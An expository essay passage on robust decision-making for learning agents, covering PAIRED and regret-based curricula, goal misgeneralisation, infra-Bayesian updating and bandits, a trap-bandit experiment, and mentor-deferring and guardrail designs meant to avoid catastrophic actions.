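To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible score on each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent, in a method they called PAIRED. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist learns the same task alongside it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze on a 13 by 13 grid by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls.
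2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

The two agents sometimes learned more complex behaviour when they trained on their ordinary scores instead of on regret, because estimated regret was noisy. The adversary always trained on regret.

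An unsolvable maze gives both agents zero, so the adversary gains nothing from it. The scoring also favours mazes that are only slightly too hard for the protagonist. An agent that reaches the goal after M of the T steps allowed scores 1 − 0.9M/T. If T is 250, the antagonist scores 0.93 on a maze it solves in 20 steps and 0.64 on one it solves in 100. If the protagonist fails both, the adversary gains more from the 20-step maze. It therefore tends to build the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve, and those mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

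PAIRED can still get stuck on unsolvable mazes at the start. In one version, the adversary chose what to put in the grid square by square. The agents learned to solve only mazes with paths about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 in the usual version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, where both agents score zero and the adversary gets no signal to improve.

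Their main theorem is that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy at any equilibrium where the adversary and the antagonist can't do better by changing together. At an equilibrium, none of the three programs can do better by changing on its own. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player whose gain is the protagonist's loss, which gives a two-player game like Wald's game against Nature.

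The condition about the adversary and antagonist changing together matters because, without it, an equilibrium can leave the protagonist with a serious weakness. Suppose the adversary builds only open floors, which both agents cross perfectly, and neither agent can solve a corridor. The adversary gains nothing by building a corridor, because the antagonist would fail too. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve corridors, because it never meets one. This is an equilibrium. Without the condition, the theory guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist performs poorly. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

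Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed to be difficult.

| How the training levels were chosen | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Lowest score | 10% | 0% |
| At random | 0% | 0% |

These results are modest, and each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten by each of five agents. The researchers had also tuned the methods on a different maze and labyrinth. The results still favour choosing environments by regret rather than by lowest score, as does a test with a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers removed the limits on how hard the adversary could push the robot, the score-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept the task feasible.

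### When regret cannot fall

Several later methods do without the antagonist. In 2021, Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced robust prioritised level replay, which generates random levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL, from 2022, also makes small edits to the levels it keeps.

All these methods can stall if the agent can't see everything it needs to know. Suppose the goal is hidden in either the left or the right arm of a T-shaped maze, and the agent scores 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the other. The agent can do no better than toss a coin, for an average score of 0. Its regret is 1 wherever the goal is, and training can't reduce it. If the agent can score at most 0.9 in ordinary mazes, its regret on them never exceeds 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes. An agent that fails every ordinary maze still satisfies minimax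 regret, because solving them wouldn't bring its largest regret below 1.

In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation. They demonstrated it using exact regret, so poor estimates did not cause it. In one game, the agent has to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some levels show which lever is correct, while others hide it and multiply the rewards and penalties by ten. The standard method trained the agent almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, and the agent failed even when the answer was visible.

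The remedy is to play the regret game repeatedly. After the first game, the agent keeps its behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose. It then minimises its largest regret on the remaining levels, changing its behaviour only in other situations, and repeats the process until no levels are left. At equilibrium, each round keeps the original bound on regret and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. With this method, the agent found the lever whenever it was visible. A simulated four-legged robot scored 257, compared with −50 under the standard method.

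Applying minimax regret afresh in every situation would be a simpler remedy, but it can undo a good plan. Suppose the agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a clue that is right 99 per cent of the time. Following the clue wins $98 on average in either level, so the agent's largest regret is $2. If the agent recalculates after seeing the clue, treating both levels as possible but ignoring how likely each was to produce that clue, its minimax regret choice is to toss a coin. Judged from the start, that choice has a largest regret of $100. MMEU agents face a similar conflict when they learn something partway through a plan. Beukman and colleagues avoid this conflict by keeping fixed any behaviour that the earlier games have already settled.

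They designed their experiments to produce stagnation and acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that existing methods measure regret too imperfectly for the adversary to settle on the levels where regret is irreducible.

### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, because that goal usually earned the same reward in training as the intended one. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether minimax regret prevents it, using three kinds of maze that a simulated mouse explores.

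| Environment | Intended goal | Wrong goal that usually agrees with it | Share of revealing levels needed with random training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

A level is revealing if pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward there, for example because the cheese is not in the corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only one training level in 1,000 is revealing. A mouse that always runs to the corner then scores at most 0.001 below the best possible average. Training that stops within that margin may therefore produce this mouse, which will fail when the cheese is usually elsewhere.

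A regret-maximising adversary would show this mouse only revealing levels. If the mouse can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.001 of that minimum is therefore within 0.001 of the best score on any mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this and its converse, that any policy within 0.001 of the best score on every mixture is within 0.001 of minimax regret.

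The guarantee covers only levels that the simulator can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct on the revealing ones. That requirement is demanding, since a designer who never thought of a situation may well have specified the wrong reward for it. Irreducible regret also weakens the guarantee if the mouse can't see the whole maze.

The experiments varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced mice that went for the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels were revealing, whereas random training needed about 10 per cent. Longer random training didn't close the gap. On Cheese on a Dish, when revealing levels were very rare, 1,500 million steps of random training did less to prevent the problem than 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods. The regret-based runs took about twice as much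 computing time per training step, far too little to explain this difference.

The best results came from ACCEL when the researchers gave it the exact highest possible score for each level. This version was highly robust in all three environments at every share they tested above zero. To compute those scores, they wrote a program that solved each maze and, for Keys and Chests, compared 21,600 possible orders for collecting the keys and opening the chests. Designers of more complicated tasks seldom have such a program.

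Without exact scores, ACCEL did worse than random training on Keys and Chests. It estimated regret by comparing the agent's current score with its highest score so far on the same level. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests on a level, and now opens one every time, this estimate is zero even though the agent could do much better.

### Estimating regret

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls such errors a fundamental challenge for these methods. ACCEL's estimate on Keys and Chests resembles one called maximum Monte Carlo. The other common estimate, positive value loss, is based on how far the agent's score exceeds its own prediction. It is biased because that prediction depends on a policy that may be poor. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the usual estimates don't approximate regret well and instead track how often the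 agent succeeds. As a result, much of the agent's training doesn't improve it.

They recommended choosing levels by learnability, which is highest for levels the agent solves some of the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) follows this advice. Learnability is easy to measure, but choosing levels by it gives up the minimax regret guarantee. A solvable level where the agent always fails may have the highest regret, but its learnability is zero until the agent happens to solve it.

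### Low regret and ruin

A simulator helps an agent learn to avoid ruin because the agent can fall off the same cliff thousands of times and start again. But a policy with low regret may still risk ruin. Dennis and colleagues used the two rows of payoffs below to argue for minimax regret over Wald's rule. To make them concrete, suppose a robot can stay where it is or cross a bridge, and can't tell whether the bridge will hold.

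| Policy | Bridge holds | Bridge collapses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cross | 100 | −1 | 1 |

The robot stays under Wald's rule and crosses under minimax regret. Crossing seems sensible if −1 represents a scratch. If it represents the loss of the robot, minimax regret has led to ruin, and it would still rank crossing above staying if the loss were scored as −99.

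A larger penalty doesn't fully solve the problem if the robot can randomise, because minimax regret can then select a lottery that risks ruin, as it did for the regulator. With a penalty of −1,000, the robot still crosses one time in eleven.

If the robot can recognise a weak bridge, it can cross the sound bridges and avoid the weak ones with no regret in either case. A minimax-regret policy must then avoid ruin, but training only brings regret close to zero. If survival scores 1 and ruin scores 0, a robot whose largest regret is 0.01 could still have a 1 per cent chance of ruin on a level where ruin was avoidable.

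Estimation errors matter most on levels that the agent has never survived. Its best score on such a level is the score for ruin, so its estimated regret is zero, just as it would be if survival were impossible. The adversary therefore has no reason to choose the level, even if a better policy would survive it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with tasks of this kind, where the agent must avoid failure but it isn't known where that is possible. The paper criticises PAIRED because its antagonist may get no learning signal. FARR, an alternative, trains a separate agent on each level it evaluates to find out what is achievable, but this takes a lot of computation when training is long.

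## An infra-Bayesian agent and a bandit with a trap

A robust planner's guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie in its uncertainty set, and training on regret covers only the levels the simulator can produce. An agent in the open world can't rely on either, because the world is more complicated than any model it can store. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how such an agent could learn and decide. It keeps the worst-case rule of MMEU but applies it to hypotheses that may describe only part of the world.

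The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented the theory in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems. They start from the fact that a learning program can't use a hypothesis that needs more computing power than the program has. The world contains the program itself, and perhaps other programs that are more complex, so the program can't use an exact description of the world. They argue that a general-purpose AI therefore never faces what learning theorists call a realizable problem, in which one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true.

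### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Bayes' rule can make an agent almost certain of a hypothesis even when every hypothesis it considers is false. Suppose an agent believes that a slot machine pays $1 on either 30 or 70 per cent of plays, and at first considers the two rates equally likely. After it sees 60 payouts in 100 plays, the odds in favour of 70 per cent are (0.7/0.3)²⁰, or more than 20 million to one. If the real rate is 60 per cent, the agent would turn down a sure 65 cents for a play worth 60 cents on average.

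Adding 60 per cent to the list would fix this case. But a list of fixed rates won't help if the payouts depend on the weather, other agents and what the agent did last week.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of distributions that have something in common. Kosoy and Appel give the example of a sequence in which every second digit is 0. The other digits may follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute, so it can't describe the whole sequence exactly. But it can use the set of all distributions under which every second digit is 0 as its hypothesis. This hypothesis is true and is enough for the agent to win every bet on those digits.

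### Scales, offsets and two kinds of mixture

The theory's basic object is an affine measure. In the simple version that programmers have implemented, it has three parts: a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, with λ and b never negative. A history is everything the agent does and observes. If f gives the utility of each history, the affine measure values f at

λ · E_μ[f] + b

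An infradistribution Ψ is a set of affine measures that meets some technical conditions. Its lower expectation is the lowest value that any of them gives:

lower expectation of f = min over (λμ, b) in Ψ of (λ · E_μ[f] + b)

The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, Ψ is an ordinary set of priors and the rule is MMEU. The scales and offsets matter only once the agent has observed something.

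An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. Suppose a bet has a chance of winning between 0.2 and 0.6 under one hypothesis, and between 0.5 and 0.9 under another. In a classical mixture, the agent weights the hypotheses and averages their worst cases. With equal weights, the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. In a Knightian mixture, the agent pools the two ranges without weights and takes the lowest chance, so the bet is worth 0.2.

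In the classical mixture, raising the second hypothesis's weight to 0.9 increases the bet's value to 0.47. The Knightian mixture doesn't assign weights to the hypotheses. Designers can nest the two kinds of mixture, so an agent can have ordinary probabilities about some questions and none about others.

### An update that remembers the other branch

Kosoy and Appel added the scale and the offset because an MMEU agent that updates each prior separately may abandon its plan when it gets new information. They illustrate the problem with a game in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The rewards follow one of two schemes, and the agent has no probability for either.

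| Scheme | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" |
| Reverse heads | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" | 0.5 for either |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. It is worth 0.5 under the copy scheme and 0.75 under the other, so it guarantees 0.5. No other plan guarantees more than 0.25.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each scheme separately, "heads" earns 1 under one scheme and 0 under the other, and so does "tails". Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

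The infra-Bayesian update changes each scheme's scale to 0.5, the probability of heads. It changes the offset to the probability of tails times what the plan would have earned on tails, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the copy scheme and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the other.

| After heads, the agent says | Copy | Reverse heads | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
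| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. The values in the last column equal those of the two complete plans before the toss, so the ranking can't change. In general, the agent restricts λμ to the histories that fit the observation, and adds to b the expected utility of the histories that the observation rules out. It then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a utility of 0 in every history is worth 0 and a utility of 1 in every history is worth 1. This last step applies the same shift and scale to every member, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

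The same method works for the three-colour urn, where the agent first prefers "black or yellow" and then hears "not yellow". If the urn has n black balls, the scale is (30 + n)/90, which is the probability of hearing "not yellow" with that urn. The offset is (60 − n)/90, because either bet would have won on yellow. Betting on black is then worth 2/3 for every n, while betting on red can be worth as little as 1/3, so the agent stays with black. Prior-by-prior updating ignores how likely the news was in each urn.

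For an agent with a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to the value of every act, so the update gives the same choices as Bayes' rule.

The agent must know its whole plan to update. If it would have said "heads" after tails, the offset under the copy scheme would be 0 and its best answer after heads would be "heads". The agent therefore gives up consequentialism, as Hanany and Klibanoff's agent does, but it keeps every prior instead of discarding those that would lead it to depart from its plan.

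### What such an agent can learn

An agent with no weights over its priors could keep guarding against the same worst case forever. Kosoy's later work shows when it can learn to do better. The setting is a bandit, a problem in which the agent pulls one of several arms each round and sees a result. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions. An adversary picks a distribution from the set each round, and its choice may depend on what has happened so far.

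One of her examples is a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The program can learn the total number of trips, but it treats the split as the adversary's choice and looks for settings that work acceptably whatever the split is.

Regret here is the agent's total shortfall from the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets. This is an easier standard than matching the best arm in hindsight. Kosoy's algorithm works in repeated cycles:

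1. It keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data well enough.
2. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward, and the arm that achieves it.
3. It pulls that arm until the results are informative enough to narrow the list of hypotheses, and then starts again.

The algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which one is true. The agent earns the reward it expected if the optimistic hypothesis is right; otherwise, its lower rewards help rule that hypothesis out.

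Kosoy proved that, for a broad class of these bandits, regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles this limit on total regret and halves the limit on average regret per round. If the gap between the hypotheses is clear enough, regret grows only as a power of log N.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) keeps the √N rate for a similar class of bandits, but reduces the bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z. It also covers agents that learn a robust Markov decision process in repeated episodes. For T episodes of H steps, with S possible situations and A actions, the bound is of order H√(S³AT), compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3) in earlier work. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶, which is 400 million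 episodes for 100 situations, four actions and ten steps. Appel and Kosoy don't address computational efficiency, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm can match their rate.

They show that the agent can benefit when nobody is working against it. An environment may fit several hypotheses at once, such as "every second digit is 0" and "every third digit is 0". An agent with low regret on all of them will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

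These theorems have little bearing on ruin. The agent always gets another round or episode, and Appel and Kosoy scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If one result loses 1,000 and the others earn at most 1, undoing that scaling multiplies the bound by about 1,000. Some problems also contain traps, mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can earn. Traps are part of the basic theory in Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which Kosoy and Appel's post now recommends to newcomers instead. If one of two doors leads to ruin and nothing distinguishes them, an agent that must choose a door can't learn which one is safe before choosing.

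### Two arms with unknown odds

The workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working program for an infra-Bayesian agent, six years after the theory, and describes it as a proof of concept. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many affine measures, but the program needs to store only the corners of the set, because one of them always gives the lowest value. The update never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow.

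As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the program a single affine measure with the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents behaved identically on four bandits.

They then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit with two arms, each paying 1 or 0. On every round, an unknown process sets the first arm's chance of paying between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent compares the lowest chance for each arm, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second. At worst, the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, and it earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it would from the first arm. An agent that always pulls the first arm can earn an average of 0.5 less per round than it would from the second, when the chances are 0.3 and 0.8.

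This experiment is a weak test of the theory. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination, such as 0.7 and 0.4. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm. So would an agent using minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule or Laplace's rule, because the second interval is the first moved up by 0.1. The experiment does show that a Bayesian needs more than the intervals to choose an arm, but most reasonable additions lead to the second arm.

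The agent also learns nothing here. It keeps pulling the second arm even if the first pays more often for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive, then lower its chance of paying as soon as the agent switched. The agent has no regret by Kosoy's standard, because it gets the 0.4 it could guarantee, but by the ordinary standard it may lose 0.3 on every round forever.

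### The trap

The more interesting experiment is a bandit in which one arm may be a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent isn't told which is which. In a safe world there are no other rewards, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives −1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but none for whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

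| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with a correct prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about 100 times that of the Bayesian with the correct prior. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. This barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, which had a catastrophe rate of 0.645. The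 rate was 0.075 with the correct prior, nearly double that of the other agents.

We can infer the length of each run and the probability that the trap goes off from these figures. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in expected reward, so the regret of 40 suggests 100 rounds. In a risky world, regret of 960 over 100 rounds is 9.6 per pull of the trap. If the trap goes off with probability q, each pull loses 1,000q − 0.4 compared with the other arm, so q is about 1 per cent. At that probability, 100 pulls would set off the trap at least once 63 per cent of the time, which is close to the catastrophe rate of 0.650 in the table.

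These inferred numbers also show how much caution is worth. Suppose the agent already knows which arm pays more often. Avoiding that arm costs 40 over the run if the world is safe and saves 960 if it is risky. If the chance of a risky world is x, avoiding the arm is better on average when

960x > 40(1 − x)

which means when x is above 4 per cent. This threshold is again an inference, not a result that Aryal and colleagues report. It suggests that the Bayesian doesn't need an accurate prior to behave cautiously. A prior of 10 or 50 per cent would have led it to avoid the trap once it knew which arm was which. The experiment used a prior of 1 per cent when the truth was 99 per cent, which is about as bad an error as one could choose.

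In the mostly safe worlds, the medians overstate the disadvantage of caution because they leave out the rare run that goes badly. On the inferred numbers, always avoiding the higher-reward arm loses 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 on average, and always pulling it loses 0.01 × 960 = 9.6. Caution still loses about four times as much if −1,000 is the right value for a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is ruin, the designer has to decide whether removing a 0.6 per cent chance of it justifies giving up 40 of the 70 that the higher-reward arm would yield in a safe world.

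Like Wald's rule, the infra-Bayesian rule doesn't make that comparison. Suppose the trap gave −41 instead of −1,000. In a risky world, the trap arm would then be worth 0.7 − 0.41 = 0.29 per pull, just below the 0.3 from the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would still avoid it, giving up 40 in a safe world to save 1 in a risky one. A Bayesian would avoid it only if the chance of a risky world were above about 98 per cent. With a trap of −10,000, that threshold falls to 0.4 per cent, so a Bayesian with the prior of 1 per cent would also avoid the arm.

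### Why the cautious agent still has accidents

The infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent in the mostly risky worlds because it had to find the trap by pulling arms. At the start, each arm is equally likely to be the trap. Using the inferred numbers, pulling either arm in a risky world has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 10) = −4.5, so the agent picks at random.

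If the arm gives a reward, it is more likely to be the one that gives rewards often, and therefore the trap, so the agent switches to the other arm. If the arm gives no reward, the agent stays with it. The median regret of 9.6 is the regret from a single pull of the trap. In a safe world the agent reasons the same way, so it avoids the better arm after finding it.

The experiment also treats a catastrophe as a large loss after which the agent keeps playing. A reward of −1,000 can occur only in a risky world, so the badly informed Bayesian would learn from it and could then switch arms. If the catastrophe were ruin, the Bayesian would learn this too late to switch. The infra-Bayesian agent would also face ruin in about one run in 25, and it has no option to stop playing.

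The agent is cautious because its designer put "safe" and "risky" into a Knightian mixture. Kosoy's bandit algorithm would instead treat them as two separate hypotheses and optimistically start by assuming the safe one is true. After finding the arm that gives rewards more often, it would keep pulling that arm until the evidence ruled out a safe world, and that evidence would most likely be a catastrophe. The same theory can therefore produce an agent that avoids the trap or one that falls into it, depending on which questions the designer regards as learnable.

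### Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues also tested the program on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor responds to the agent's policy. One box holds $1. A second holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The program chose correctly on both sides of this threshold because it evaluates whole policies, including their effect on the prediction. However, it was given every payoff and the predictor's accuracy, so the test involved no Knightian uncertainty or learning. Evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends taking one box.

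### How far the experiments support the theory

The experiments test the effect of a bad prior, not the problem that motivated infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that copes when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents both always include the true world among their hypotheses, but the Bayesian gives it a probability of 1 per cent when it should be 99.

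Suppose the designer's list of hypotheses is incomplete and leaves out the case where the arm that pays less often is the trap. The infra-Bayesian agent would look for that arm and keep pulling it. It would set off the trap in about 63 per cent of 100-round runs, as often as the Bayesian with the wrong prior did in the original experiment. A broader hypothesis, such as "either arm may be a trap", would cover this case. But both arms would then have similar worst cases, and the agent would have little basis for choosing between them.

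The program is also very small. It handles bandits and one-step problems with a few possible outcomes, using hand-written hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues list large hypothesis classes, continuous states and decisions over several steps as future work. They acknowledge that the program's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't achieve the √N rate Kosoy proved for her algorithm.

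## Agents that stop and ask when the worst case looks bad

The infra-Bayesian agent could find the trap only by pulling arms, which sometimes led to a catastrophe. Asking someone who already knew which arm to avoid would have been safer. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case but can let a mentor choose its action at any step. The mentor might be a human operator or an older program that people trust.

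They wanted to prevent failures that nobody has thought of, since designers can program an agent to avoid any failure they can describe. They doubted that robust planning could do this, because its uncertainty sets have to be accurate everywhere, which requires data about the failures the planner should avoid.

### How the agent decides

The agent has a list of world models, possibly an infinite one. Each model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the action the agent takes. The agent also has a list of mentor models, which predict what the mentor would do. It starts with a prior over each list and updates both by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

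1. It ranks the world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a chosen share β of its belief.
2. It finds the lowest value that any kept model gives to each policy, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their posterior probabilities, and calculates the value of the mentor's policy in that world.
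4. It hands the decision to the mentor if this value exceeds its own policy's lowest value by more than a random positive amount, or if that lowest value is zero.

Values are scaled to between 0 and 1. The second step applies MMEU, using the kept models as the set of priors. The designer chooses β, and the evidence then determines which models are in the set.

### Three models of a reactor

Suppose a program runs a chemical reactor and can either keep the temperature where it is or raise it. It has three models of what would happen.

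| Model | Posterior probability | Value of present temperature | Value of running hotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises a lot | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Output rises slightly | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| The vessel bursts | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0 |

With β at 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models, which together hold 0.97 of its belief. Running hotter is then worth at least 0.65, so the agent turns up the temperature. With β at 0.99, it must also keep the third model. The lowest value of running hotter then falls to 0, so the agent stays at the present temperature.

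The less pessimistic agent ignores the 3 per cent chance of a burst, which can make it bolder than a Bayesian. Suppose a burst is so bad that, on the same scale, the present temperature is worth 0.99 and running hotter is worth 0.999, 0.991 or, if the burst happens, 0. A Bayesian calculates an expected value of about 0.97 for running hotter, so it leaves the temperature alone. The agent with β at 0.95 compares 0.991 with 0.99 and turns the temperature up.

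Suppose the agent with β at 0.99, using the values in the table, is sure that its mentor would run the reactor hotter. It usually draws the first model, in which the mentor's policy is worth 0.90, or 0.30 more than its own. If the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest it could be, the agent asks about 14 per cent of the time. If the mentor then runs the reactor hotter, the vessel may burst, and the mentor will have caused the disaster. If the vessel holds, a model that predicted an immediate burst is refuted, and the agent will run the reactor hotter too.

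The agent judges its own policies by the worst case but the mentor's by a single random draw. If it judged both by the worst case, it would hardly ever ask, because it has already chosen the policy with the best worst case.

Wald's rule left the regulator with a tie when every act might end in ruin. The zero condition helps in this case because it makes the agent always ask. But it applies only when the worst-case value is exactly zero. If the agent's best policy had a worst-case value of 0.001 and the mentor's policy looked worth 0.9, the agent would ask only about 45 per cent of the time.

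### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter proved that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the chance of asking falls to zero. This holds for any β below 1, provided that the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists with a positive prior, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The result doesn't establish how long the agent will take to catch up. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps make the usual limits on total regret impossible in environments this general.

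Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, such as a burst vessel. It limits the chance that the agent itself will ever be the first to cause it:

chance that the agent causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior probability the agent assigns to a copy of the real world that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever.

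As long as the event hasn't happened, the copy predicts as well as the truth, so any evidence against one counts equally against the other. Unlucky observations can lower both posterior probabilities, but the chance that they ever fall to a hundredth of their prior values is at most 1 in 100. If β is high enough, the copy therefore stays among the kept models. Any policy that would cause the event at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better policy or asks the mentor.

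Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it, but the agent's list of world models must include the doomed copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by assuming that a program can check for the event within somewhat tighter limits.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. If the copy has a prior of one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to limit the chance of the event to 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes every decision, so that the agent begins with more confidence in the true world. This also raises the probability of the copy, but the copy stays as unlikely relative to the true world as it was at the start.

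The agent also can't be run except with very simple lists of models. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that takes the minimum over models at every step of a plan instead of once for the whole plan. It can therefore combine incompatible models, as the robust planner did with a wet-season river and a dry-season desert, which can make it more pessimistic than the agent they defined.

### Rejecting actions that might cause harm

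Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail, a separate program that checks each action before an agent takes it. It estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which theory that is, but an action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks so.

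Counting every theory equally would give absurd ones too much influence, so the guardrail considers only theories that are probable enough given the evidence. A theory qualifies if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. In the reactor example, the burst model has 3 per cent of the total probability. With α at 0.01, the guardrail includes this model and rejects the higher temperature. With α at 0.05, it excludes the model and puts the chance of a burst at zero, which is less cautious than the plain average of 3 per cent.

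Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set. When it is, the highest estimate of harm in the set is at least as high as the true theory's estimate. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.00005.

They also proved a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It takes the largest product of any theory's posterior probability and its estimate of harm, then divides that by δ times the prior of the true theory. Suppose the largest product comes from a theory with a posterior of 0.5 that gives an action a 1 per cent chance of harm. With the same prior and δ, the upper limit is 0.005/0.00005 = 100, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

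If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least the true probability of harm. But the proof doesn't show how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its past affects what it does next.

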